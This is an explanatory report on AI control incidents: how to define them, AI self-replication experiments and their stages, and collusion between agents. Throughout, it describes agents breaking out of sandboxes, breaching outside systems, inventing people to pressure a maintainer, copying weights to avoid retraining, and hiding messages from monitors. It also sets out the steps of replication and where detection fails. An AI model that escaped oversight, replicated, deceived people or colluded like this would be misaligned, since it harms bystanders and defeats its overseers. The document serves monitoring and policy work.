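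California's exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception is sensible, because someone testing whether a model lies should not have to file a report when it does. The exception would not be sensible if it also covered harm to bystanders. In AISI's most serious case, the testers had given agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters. An agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people online to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused. AISI said that the deception appeared "without specific prompting". The maintainer had not agreed to take part in a test and faced the same pressure as if there had been none.

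The definitions also differ on how long a loss of control must last. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts only cases with no clear way to regain control, which excludes everything that has happened so far. The UN panel and the US agencies set no minimum duration. It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack meets the UN definition. OpenAI could have shut its agents down at any point during the attack, but the people able to do so did not know it was happening. If control only requires the ability to shut the agents down, OpenAI never lost it, but if it also requires being in a position to do so in time, OpenAI had lost it for at least two days. The second reading seems better suited to monitoring, because the ability to shut agents down gives no protection when nobody knows it is needed.

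### The definitions applied to four events

The table applies each definition to the Hugging Face breach, the AISI maintainer case, the AWS outage of December 2025, and a typical user report, in which someone posts a conversation where a chatbot lied about what it had done. California officials have given a view on the Hugging Face breach. The other entries are judgements based on the wording of the definitions and the known facts, and several could change with more information.

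| Definition | Hugging Face breach | AISI maintainer case | AWS outage | User's report of a deceptive chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel: humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop the system | Probably, until the attack ended | Doubtful; one refusal was enough to block the code | Doubtful; engineers restored the service in 13 hours | No |
| US control incident: significant uninstructed breach of the operator's limits | Yes | Yes | Probably, if deletion went beyond the implied task | No, unless the chatbot can act through tools |
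| EU Code: risk of losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Strong evidence of the risk | Evidence of the risk | Weak evidence | Weak evidence, though deception is on the list |
| California SB 53: death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer | No, according to state officials | No; nobody was hurt and the target was an outsider | No | No; the person deceived was a user |
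| New York's bill: potential for serious harm is enough | Probably | Possibly | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| *International AI Safety Report* 2025: no clear path to regaining control | No | No | No | No |

The AWS outage is the most instructive of the four. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, but that would not by itself rule the outage out as a control incident, because the US guidance includes exploiting a misconfiguration "introduced by human error" among its examples. The classification depends on whether an engineer who asks for a bug fix has implicitly ruled out deleting the whole environment, and most engineers would say they have. Bollinger and colleagues present the outage as an example of how loss of control could emerge in ordinary use, but they also wrote in June 2026 that nobody had confirmed a real-world case. They can hold both views because an event can be a warning sign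 of loss of control without being a case of it.

The chatbot report fails nearly every test because a single transcript rarely shows what the user typed earlier or whether the chatbot was confused or deceptive. But a few hundred similar transcripts from one model might reveal a pattern that its developer had missed.

### Bad engineering or misaligned agents

Some experts think "loss of control" is the wrong description of these events. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University in Sweden, argues that software has no purposes apart from the specifications, incentives and tests that its developers chose. In The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, she says deceptive behaviour is therefore evidence about the developer's safety work, "not about an emergent will by the software". She objects to calling an agent reckless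 because this shifts responsibility away from the company that failed to contain it and makes technical research look like the main remedy. She thinks governments should impose testing duties, liability and conditions for release.

Plenty in the record supports her. OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials and impossible tasks, and let a test continue after an alert. The agents also reached several outside accounts. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said of those accounts that "the front door was left open", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*.

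The UN panel accepts much of this, calling the neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation of the breach and its immediate lesson. But Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, argues that loss of control requires three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He says all three were present in July. Poor security accounts only for the environment. In passages of its brief quoted by Common Dreams, the panel distinguishes misalignment from ordinary error. Greater competence reduces errors caused by a lack of knowledge, but it may worsen the behavior of a system whose actions consistently serve a goal that conflicts with its user's intentions, because it helps the system reach that goal.

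Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* disputes that the goal was the agents' own. It argues that they broke out to serve an assigned goal more perfectly, which is obedience rather than rebellion. This is only partly convincing. OpenAI's instructions said that any route other than the specified weakness would count as a failure, so the agents were not serving the goal in their instructions, though they may well have been serving the one their training had rewarded, which was to produce a flag. Philip Torr, an engineering professor at Oxford, similarly told Scientific American that the breach shows "the problem of misspecified goals". But a goal can come entirely from the developer's mistakes and still conflict with what the developer wants, so Dignum could be right about who is responsible and the panel right about what went wrong.

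The two readings lead to different predictions. If faulty containment is the only cause, closing the gaps should end the problem. If training has given models unwanted goals, they should look for other gaps, and more capable models should find more of them.

Events at OpenAI after 4 July support the panel's view. OpenAI rebuilt the package service and repaired the known flaw, but within two days of resuming its tests, agents were again using the service to exchange messages. IST also notes that, according to OpenAI, earlier models had encountered the same weakness in the sandbox and given up. Greater capability seems to have made the problem worse, although it was not the only change, because OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent. A smaller case is harder to blame on unclear instructions. An OpenAI model told to post its results only to the messaging service Slack spent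 about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub.

Other evidence supports an engineering explanation. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents broke into infrastructure far less often when they had the instructions and surrounding software of a real product. Anthropic's misconfigured tests also fit Dignum's account fairly well, because Anthropic had misinformed the model about where it was.

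A cleaner test would take models that differ in strength but have similar training, and give them the same clear rules and a sandbox with one deliberate gap. Researchers would then close the gap and see which models searched for another. If companies also published the prompts from past incidents, as IST asks, outsiders could tell whether a model had ignored a rule or never received it. For now, the panel's reading seems stronger for the Hugging Face breach, and the engineering reading seems stronger for Anthropic's cases.

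This is a good reason to keep the dispute out of the definition. The US text does not mention goals or motives. A company that reports a control incident has to describe what its agent did and which limit the agent breached, and it can do that without explaining why the agent acted as it did.

### How wide to draw the line

A broad definition will include trivial cases. Anadolu mentions an Australian man whose agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system to get him into a full Pilates class and cancelled another customer's place. Bollinger and colleagues report that the Loss of Control Observatory, a project of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, has documented hundreds of incidents from conversations users posted online. If analysts received all of these in the same queue as the Hugging Face breach, they might take longer to get to it.

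The drawbacks of a narrow definition are easier to see after 2026. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also failed to cover incidents at Anthropic and Meta, as well as one in May in which agents that Reuters linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website. A law that requires reports only after an injury cannot give warning of the first one. A definition that is too broad seems better than one that is too narrow, because an analyst can discard a trivial report in a few minutes, but nobody can recover the evidence from an incident that a company never recorded.

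There may also be fewer cases than critics fear. Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems. It found six such runs, about one in 23,500, and grouped them into three incidents. A rule that covered only such cases would be far narrower than the US definition but would still apply when nobody was hurt. It would have covered the Hugging Face breach but not the June takeover of OpenAI's package service, which was the better warning.

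Grading events by severity avoids having to choose a single threshold for loss of control. IST uses a scale that runs from Level 0, normal operation, to Level 5, a fundamental compromise of the means of control. An event reaches Level 2 when it moves from a test environment into real systems and several pieces of evidence point to the same worrying behaviour. IST puts the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's incidents and the AISI maintainer case at this level. The scale is rather coarse, since IST considers the maintainer case the most concerning of the three but gives it the same grade as the others. But a report can start at a low level and be raised as facts come in, which would suit a victim who does not yet know whose agent broke in or why.

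The US agencies' definition covers only "significant" actions, and they list severity scores as future work. Until those scores exist, each company will decide for itself which of its agents' actions were significant.

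## Attempts by AI systems to copy themselves

People who notice an AI agent misbehaving can usually switch it off, but that doesn't stop a second copy already running on a computer they don't know about. A replication attempt is an action an AI system takes towards making or starting a running copy of itself on computers it has no authority to use. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which researchers told a model to copy itself. Models got much further in the 2026 tests than in earlier ones.

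### What models managed in 2026

On 12 October, Anthropic published experiments on whether small models could spread across cheap household devices. According to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026), the researchers linked fifteen off-brand $55 Android TV boxes and ran a Google model with 26 billion weights across them. The boxes produced about 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, so a 500-token page would take about 21 minutes.

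Anthropic tested copying on eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, spread to all eight in four out of five runs. Anthropic had left a control port open on each device with no password, and it calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 is far too large for a TV box. It ran on a separate server and installed a small Llama model on each device rather than a copy of itself, as Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) explains. Models with under 30 billion weights could do the separate steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence, according to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026).

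In May, the AI safety group Palisade Research had published a harder test in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026). Each agent also had to break into a vulnerable server before setting up a working model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single data-centre chip, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs (33%), not counting 11 runs in which it refused. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), compared with 2 of 36 (6%) for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. The Claude models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model. In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

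In June, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, a Canadian and British team, reported in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that they had built a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, around a small open-weight model. They released it fifteen times on an isolated network of 33 machines, for seven days each time. On average, the worm copied itself to 20.4 machines, and the longest chain reached seven generations. Some machines were too weak to run the model, so the copies there sent their queries to a stronger machine that the worm had already taken over. The number of infected machines is therefore higher than the number of copies that could survive alone.

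Critics mostly doubt that these results would hold in the real world. Palisade's servers each had one simple weakness and no intrusion detection. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares such environments to "soft jelly". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's post.

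Both are fair comments on the present danger, but they are weaker as objections to the trend, because Palisade's targets remained equally easy to break into while the success rate rose from 6% to 81%. O'Reilly's complaint also applies less to Guan and colleagues, who gave their network weaknesses common in real companies. Three of those weaknesses became public only after the model's training ended.

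### A copy of the weights or a new session

An agent that runs on a provider's model, such as one from Anthropic or OpenAI, can copy itself without copying the model's weights. It opens another session on the provider's service and passes on its instructions and notes. The LessWrong discussion *personality self replicators* treats this as a distinct kind of replication because the agent never controls the model it depends on.

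This sort of copy is much easier to make, since the files are small and the provider's servers do most of the computing. It is also easier to stop, because the provider can close the account. Bollinger and colleagues argue that access to a provider's service is becoming more important than stolen weights, since the strongest models run through a few cloud companies. The main difficulty is identifying which accounts the copies are using. An API key is a password that lets software use a customer's account, and Anthropic expects some future replicators to be "effective API key thieves", according to The Indian Express' *AI could ‘self-replicate’ and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* (2026). A provider may see only an increase in an existing customer's usage.

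A copy that holds its own weights has no provider to cut it off. *How to Count AIs* (2026) questions whether taking the weights would count as the agent escaping, since the agent might care only about its own fate and see the copy as a different agent. A monitor can leave that question open, because a port whose booking system is under attack has the same problem whether or not the copy is the same agent.

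### The stages of replication

In 2024, METR described "rogue replication" as a threat from agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. In 2025, AISI released RepliBench, a set of 86 tests that Black, Stickland and colleagues built around four abilities: obtaining resources, acquiring model weights, setting up a copy and keeping it running for long periods. They tested five models and concluded that none posed a credible threat yet, although the models could do many of the steps needed to replicate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families.

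AISI later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though it still judged real-world success unlikely. These figures are for separate tasks. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of passing each of four stages, it would pass all four only 13% of the time.

An agent running on a closed model ordinarily can't reach its own weights, which are on the developer's servers. To copy them, it would have to move a very large file out of the company, and the developer is most likely to notice. But the agent can avoid this by copying an open-weight model instead. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent worked out that the Qwen model was publicly available and downloaded it from Hugging Face without anyone suggesting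 it. Hugging Face would have little reason to find such a download suspicious.

The copy then needs a computer. Barnett points out that even a leading model needs only a few chips to run. Qwen3.6-27B needs one, which rents for about $170–340 a week at the prices Air and colleagues give. An agent that rents has to get that money, and a cloud company or bank may ask who the customer is. Anthropic mentions a model that "scams people for compute credits" as one possibility, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* (2026). The victims might report the fraud without suspecting an AI system.

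An AI system that breaks into servers to copy itself avoids paying to rent them. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding servers that are reachable, badly defended and equipped with suitable chips. An agent inside an AI company is already close to many such servers. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, METR concluded in 2026 that models could run small rogue deployments inside AI companies, although they were still very bad at parts of the task. Only the company itself would be likely to notice such a deployment.

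Starting the copy is hard because the weights need the right software to run. In Palisade's test, Claude Opus 4.5 moved the weights to the target in 32 of 37 runs but got a working copy in only six. The owner of the target machine is best placed to observe this stage. O'Reilly thinks that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new victim would be far too conspicuous for a careful attacker. This is probably right for an ordinary office, but Air and colleagues note that transfers of this size are routine in firms that work with AI.

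The last stage, surviving attempts at removal, has the weakest evidence. Palisade ended its own chain after three hops, and Guan and colleagues deliberately gave their worm no means of hiding. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence on replication "speculative" because only two studies concerned it and their results conflicted. Neither showed a model replicating over a sustained period against realistic obstacles. The 2026 tests partly address this by adding break-ins and chains of copies, but none shows how long copies last when defenders are hunting for them.

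Internet providers and cloud companies could notice copies at this stage, but each sees only its own customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that once copies run on machines with many different owners, no party has the authority to shut them all down. Shutting down the Palisade chain would already have required four countries to cooperate. Copies could also spread before anyone detects them. Each copy in the chain took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while Air and colleagues quote a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

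### Whether a model would try

Researchers at Fudan University claimed that AI had already crossed a "red line" by copying itself. In their first study, according to Živě.cz's *AI se umí zduplikovat!*, a Llama model succeeded in 50% of trials and a Qwen model in 90%. Critics object that the researchers told the models to "replicate yourself" and gave them a command line on the machine that held their weights. In a later Fudan study, a smaller Qwen model succeeded in 70% of trials, again with direct access to the target.

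The criticism seems right, because the models did not have to obtain weights, money or a computer, and a person had told them to copy themselves. The studies still showed that models that are weak by today's standards could start copies of themselves. Whether this crossed a red line depends on whether the line is drawn at the ability to replicate or at replicating without permission.

Evidence on whether models are inclined to copy themselves is more mixed. Air and colleagues report that AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, even as models became more capable of it. They describe an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When the model had an opportunity to copy out its weights, it did so in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control. Uuk and colleagues caution that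 this behaviour depended heavily on what the researchers had told the model about the threat.

Other tests give an agent a job and check whether it copies itself while doing it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) uses two such situations. In the first, the agent has to keep a service evenly spread across several machines, so starting another copy may simply be part of its work. In the second, an automated process keeps shutting services down. This situation is more informative because the agent can copy itself to avoid termination.

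Developers have given replication less weight in their safety rules. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic no longer lists it among the abilities that trigger its ASL-3 safeguards, and OpenAI has moved it to a research category that does not delay a release. A monitor therefore can't assume that decisions about releasing a model will lead developers to disclose replication test results.

### How fast copies could multiply

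In a simple model, each copy pays for *b* new copies a week, and defenders then find and shut down a share *d* of all copies. A population of *N* copies becomes *N*(1 + *b*)(1 − *d*) after one week, so it grows only if (1 + *b*)(1 − *d*) is above 1, or equivalently if *d* is below *b*/(1 + *b*).

If *b* = 0.2, 100 copies become 120 in a week. If running a copy costs $250 a week and starting one costs another $250, each copy has to bring in $300 a week to fund this growth. To hold the number steady, defenders have to shut down 20 of the 120 copies, or 16.7%, each week. If they shut down only 10% a week, the population grows by 8% a week and doubles in about nine weeks. If they shut down 25% a week, it halves in less than seven weeks.

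These numbers are assumed, but past clean-ups give some idea of what *d* might be. Mirai, a network of hijacked household devices, spread in 2016. When internet providers quarantined infected customers, 92% of the infections disappeared within 14 days, according to La Nouvelle Tribune, compared with 74% where customers received no notice. At a steady rate, this is 72% and 49% of the remaining infections each week.

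Anthropic expects a household replicator to have a doubling time of days. If copies doubled every five days without removals, the break-even *d* would be 62%, and quarantine would shrink the population. If they doubled every three days, the break-even *d* would be 80%, and even quarantine would be too slow. In both cases the population would still grow under a clean-up at the 49% rate. The comparison may overstate how well defenders would do, because providers already knew how to recognise Mirai.

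The model assumes an endless supply of targets, but *b* would fall as the easy ones ran out. A simulator that Palisade built from its test results makes the same assumption. It produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, doubling about every 53 minutes, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that Palisade calls this an upper limit. The model also omits learning from earlier failures, which could raise *b*. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* (2026) reports that when a small model in Anthropic's tests passed notes from one generation to the next, its success rate at setting itself up rose from 45% to between 61% and 84%.

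The share *d* would change too. A defender who learns to recognise one copy may find thousands at once, but the surviving copies will tend to be the hardest to find. Luck also matters when there are only a few copies, since defenders may happen to catch them all early. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) models agents that collaborate and finds that their population must reach a threshold to take off, whereas the simple formula gives three copies the same growth rate as three thousand.

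The number of copies is also a poor measure of what they can do together. Anthropic estimates that a network the size of Kimwolf, which hijacked over two million devices, could hold about 133,000 copies of a small model, but their combined computing power would be at most that of about 40 top data-centre chips.

Even so, a few missed copies can undo a clean-up. Suppose defenders remove 99 of 100 copies and then go back to finding 10% a week. With *b* at 0.2, the remaining copy would have 100 successors after about 60 weeks, unless it happened to be eliminated first.

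### Grading an attempt

A report of a replication attempt could record whether anyone told the system to copy itself, which stage the attempt reached, whether it stayed inside the test environment, who stopped it and how many copies remain unaccounted for. The table applies this format to three real cases and an invented one.

| Case | Instructed? | Stage reached | Where | Stopped by | Copies unaccounted for |
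|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade's chain across four machines | Yes | Working copies on three further machines | Inside the test, on machines Palisade had set up | The researchers | None reported |
| Anthropic's GLM-5.2 runs | Yes | A different model running on up to eight devices | Inside the test, on simulated devices | End of the test | None reported |
| AISI's incident of July 2026 | No | No copying reported | Outside, on the live internet | AISI's staff | Not applicable |
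| Invented: an agent told to keep a service online rents a server and starts a copy of itself there | Partly | One working copy | Outside | The cloud company, which closed the account | Unknown until somebody checks what the copy sent elsewhere |

In the invented case, nobody told the agent to copy itself, but somebody gave it a job in which copying was an obvious shortcut, so "instructed" needs a value between yes and no. As with other control incidents, knowing whether the agent was instructed helps in choosing a remedy. It matters much less for judging urgency, because a copy will spread at the same rate whoever started it.

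The report should record the furthest stage the system reached and whose model is now running. A strict definition of self-replication would exclude GLM-5.2's runs and all of Palisade's runs with closed models, because the agents installed a different model. A monitor should include such cases when they happen outside a test, because an agent that installs a substitute with the same instructions on a stranger's computer leaves the victim no better off than if it had copied itself.

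AISI's incident scores zero for copying, although its agents targeted real people and organisations, so a replication grade has to be used alongside a general severity scale such as IST's. The incident also shows why it matters who stopped an attempt. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its own security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. If someone outside AISI had noticed first, the same actions would have pointed to a failure in AISI's monitoring as well as its test environment. A report should also distinguish a model that refused or gave up from one that somebody stopped, because only in the second case did the outcome depend on a defender acting quickly enough.

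The number of missing copies will often be the hardest entry to fill in. Barnett argues that outsiders may be unable to verify that every copy of a model has been deleted, even when its owner has deleted them all. The entry should therefore be "none" only if somebody has checked the transfer records and the machines they lead to. Otherwise it should be "unknown", and the case should stay open even after every known copy is off.

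## Collusion and other unintended coordination between AI agents

The freight broker's agent was plainly interfering with somebody else's system when it moved rivals' containers down the port's queue. Its regular swaps of loading slots with another firm's agent are harder to judge, because firms also swap slots for good reasons. These swaps were harmful because they shut everyone else out.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) divides failures among agents into three kinds. Miscoordination means agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two agents of one haulage company send trucks to the same crane. Conflict means agents with different goals fail to cooperate, for instance by draining a resource they all depend on. Collusion is unwanted cooperation. Training agents to work together better may reduce miscoordination and conflict but make collusion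 easier.

The same taxonomy lists seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures. Agents may know different things (information asymmetries) or be unable to make credible promises (commitment and trust). Small changes in one part of a network can alter the behaviour of the whole (network effects), and agents that adapt to one another can create feedback loops (destabilising dynamics). Training and competition may favour agents with undesirable behaviour (selection pressures). A group may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has (emergent agency). Groups also give attackers new vulnerabilities to exploit (multi-agent security).

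### Four explanations for one pattern

Suppose the port notices that two agents' bookings fit together suspiciously well. At least four things could explain it.

| Explanation | What is happening at the port | Do the agents exchange messages? | Would it stop if the agents no longer reacted to each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised cooperation | The port runs an exchange where agents may swap slots | Usually | Yes |
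| Tacit coordination | Each agent has learned that taking the other's usual slots brings retaliation, so both hold back | No | Yes |
| Explicit collusion | The agents arrange by message to keep a third firm out | Yes | Yes |
| Identical mistakes | Both agents run on one model, which misreads the port's time format, so both cancel the same firm's bookings | No | No |

Authorised cooperation and explicit collusion can produce the same logs. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know the port's rules and what the owners asked for. Even the owners' approval doesn't rule out collusion, since two firms can approve a scheme that cheats a third.

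Identical mistakes are easy to confuse with tacit coordination. Hammond and colleagues point out that two agents' decisions can be correlated through a common cause, without communication. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) consider this the fundamental difficulty in monitoring, because shared training data or similar designs can make independent agents look coordinated.

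Unintended coordination can do as much harm as collusion. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes shopping agents that all move their users to the cheapest insurer on the same day. The insurer then raises its price, and the agents all leave for the next one. Although nobody has colluded, the insurers face swings in demand as large as an organised boycott would cause. A monitor would want to know about such a case, but punishing the agents' owners would achieve little. The useful remedies are delays and a wider variety of models.

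### Agreement, intent and effect

Competition law has historically required an agreement or concerted practice between competitors, as Mondaq's *Algorithmic Pricing And AI-Powered Evidence Avoidance* explains. This works when people make the agreement and software carries it out. In a 2016 British case, two sellers of celebrity posters on Amazon had agreed not to undercut each other and programmed their repricing software accordingly. When the software malfunctioned, employees complained to one another by email, which made the agreement clear. The law can also apply to competitors who knowingly let the same program set their prices. It is harder to apply to separate programs that each learn, without being told to collude, that high prices are profitable.

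An agreement is hard to find in that last case, because the agents may never exchange a message and their owners may not know about the coordination. If both agents run on the same model, they may behave alike for that reason alone. Intent is also hard to find, because a simple trading program has nothing that resembles it. An agent built on a language model writes out its reasoning, but that text may not determine its actions.

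Competition authorities are already considering collusion that involves no agreement between people. *Neue Gefahr* (trend, 2026) reports that Natalie Harsdorf, the head of Austria's competition authority, warned in December that price-fixing by AI agents or algorithms was already an issue in the United States. National Law Review's *AI and Consumer Markets* reports that Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) sees a risk of collusion between agents even where the people behind them have agreed nothing. Mondaq's *When Bots Set Prices* reports that the CMA also worries about algorithms that respond predictably to market events, because rivals can coordinate with a predictable competitor without contacting it.

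Linklaters lawyers expect regulators to ask whether a company could reasonably have predicted or prevented the outcome. That test replaces intent with something closer to negligence. Prompers, Ford and Plötz conclude in *Agentic AI* that a company cannot escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm made the decision. In Mint's *Agentic AI can run amok*, a columnist fears that existing legal doctrine may now reach too far. Nine years earlier, the same columnist worried that the law could not reach such cases at all.

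Collusion could be defined by its effect, without requiring agreement or intent. Under this definition, agents collude when they respond to one another in a way that leaves other people, or the agents' own deployers, worse off than if each agent had acted independently. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, applies a similar idea inside a single system. It uses the agents' actions to measure how far a subgroup pursues an unintended goal at the expense of the goal the whole group is supposed to share.

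Both halves of the definition are necessary. If agents didn't have to respond to one another, identical mistakes would count as collusion. The harm requirement excludes cases like a 2011 accident on Amazon that Hammond and colleagues call harmless. Two simple pricing bots kept reacting to each other until both were asking about $24 million for a biology textbook.

A definition by effect covers lawful conduct. A shopkeeper who matches a rival's price may be responding to a competitor at customers' expense, but has not agreed anything with anyone. This would be a serious problem if the definition were used to decide who pays a fine. It matters less for monitoring, where a report only prompts a closer look. The harder problem is the comparison with independent behaviour, which nobody can observe directly and researchers have to estimate or recreate.

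### What pricing experiments have found

Pricing is the one area where researchers can calculate exactly how agents would behave if they acted independently. In the standard experiment, two sellers offer similar products and set new prices in every round. At the competitive price, neither seller could earn more in that round by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of both firms would charge. With a cost of 1 per unit, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price is about 1.93.

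Calvano and colleagues (2020) had Q-learning programs set all the prices in this market. These programs try out prices, keep a running score of how well each one worked and increasingly choose the best. They learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Because they needed long training, some doubted that real firms would see the same result.

In work first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents running on GPT-4 set prices, without any special training. Each agent saw the last 100 rounds and its own notes, and could not contact its rival. The researchers told every agent to maximise long-run profit. They also warned half the agents against undermining profitability, and reminded the other half that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Over 21 runs of 300 rounds with each instruction, both groups priced above the competitive level.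 Prices were much higher with the warning, and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price.

The same researchers then rewound finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with text about avoiding a price war. The agent set higher prices than in the original run. This test, which no investigator could run on a human cartel, gives good evidence that the written reasoning affected the price.

The result depends a good deal on the model and the wording of the instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the warning about profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price but only about 5% above the monopoly price. With the reminder about undercutting, 29% ended above the competitive price, and the average price was slightly below it. Yet agents given the reminder reacted more strongly to their rival's last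 price, so a strong reaction alone is poor evidence of collusion.

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) asked in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* whether high prices would persist when sellers differed from each other, as real firms do. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. A patient agent had instructions to maximise profit over a long period, and a short-sighted one gave most weight to immediate profit.

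| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a model less than half the size | 21% |
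| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most differences between the sellers weakened the effect, but a difference in model size barely changed it, because the larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Adding a third seller strengthened the effect, while adding a fourth and fifth weakened it. A regulator therefore couldn't assume that a market is safe because it has three sellers or because its sellers use models of different strengths.

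These are small artificial markets, and Keppo and colleagues acknowledge that there is little public data because companies have only recently started using language models for pricing. The best field evidence concerns older software. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues report that margins rose by 28% in areas with two competitors, while *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives roughly 36% for areas with two or three. The two figures may come from different versions of the same study. Keppo and colleagues add that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted an algorithm. If the software had simply been better at judging demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too, so coordination is the more likely explanation.

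### Agents that work against their operator

When pricing agents collude, their owner usually profits at its customers' expense. Agents can also cooperate against the people who deployed them. Under the definition by effect, the attack on Hugging Face would count as collusion, because the agents acted on one another's messages, harmed another company and defeated the purpose of OpenAI's test.

Controlled tests of this behaviour are at an early stage. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenters «samarbeidsevner»*, reports that an Anthropic experiment on how well agents work together led to cooperation on prices and to sabotage. *Colosseum* opens a secret channel between some of the agents in a group to see how the group's behaviour changes. It scores the agents' actions separately from their messages. This is sensible, because agents could discuss a scheme without carrying it out, or carry one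 out without discussing it. Language models can also hide messages inside ordinary-looking text, as *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) recounts, so a transcript that looks harmless doesn't rule out hidden messages.

Some researchers therefore look at a model's internal activity as well as its text. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) introduced NARCBench, a set of scenarios for testing whether detectors based on internal activity still work in unfamiliar settings. In *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, Molinari and Bettineschi (2026) used NARCBench to study DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Before replying, 86% of colluding agents showed internal signs of misrepresentation, concealment or remorse. In runs where their method detected collusion, it separated the colluding pair from the other agents 99% of the time,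 but it could not identify which of the two groups was colluding.

These figures may overstate what the detectors can do. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) points out that in the standard tests, every colluding agent had been told to collude and no honest agent had, so a detector could score well just by picking up on the instruction. The researchers tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction but refused it. One detector that had caught 93% of cases with 1% false alarms turned out to rely mostly on the instruction. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to form a group, so a detector of this kind might have missed the group.

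### The profit-gain index

For markets, economists have a simple measure of how far an outcome lies between competition and monopoly:

profit-gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A value of 0 means sellers earn what they would under competition, and 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist. Suppose each seller earns 0.31, when the competitive profit would be 0.22 and the monopoly profit 0.34. The index is (0.31 − 0.22) / (0.34 − 0.22) = 0.75, so the sellers have captured three quarters of the extra profit that a perfect cartel could have made.

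The competitive and monopoly figures here are the rounded profits per seller in the experimental market described above, with the size of the market set to 1. Each seller would earn 0.31 if both charged 1.73, the average price in seven of Garra's runs with the warning about profitability. But Garra calculates the index from prices and gets 0.57 for those runs. This differs from the profit-based index because profit rises steeply just above the competitive price and levels off towards the monopoly price. Anyone reporting an index should therefore specify whether it is based on prices or profits.

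Outside an experiment, someone has to estimate the competitive profit from costs and demand, which the sellers may keep secret. If the true competitive profit in the example were 0.28 instead of 0.22, the index would fall from 0.75 to 0.50 with no change in the sellers' behaviour.

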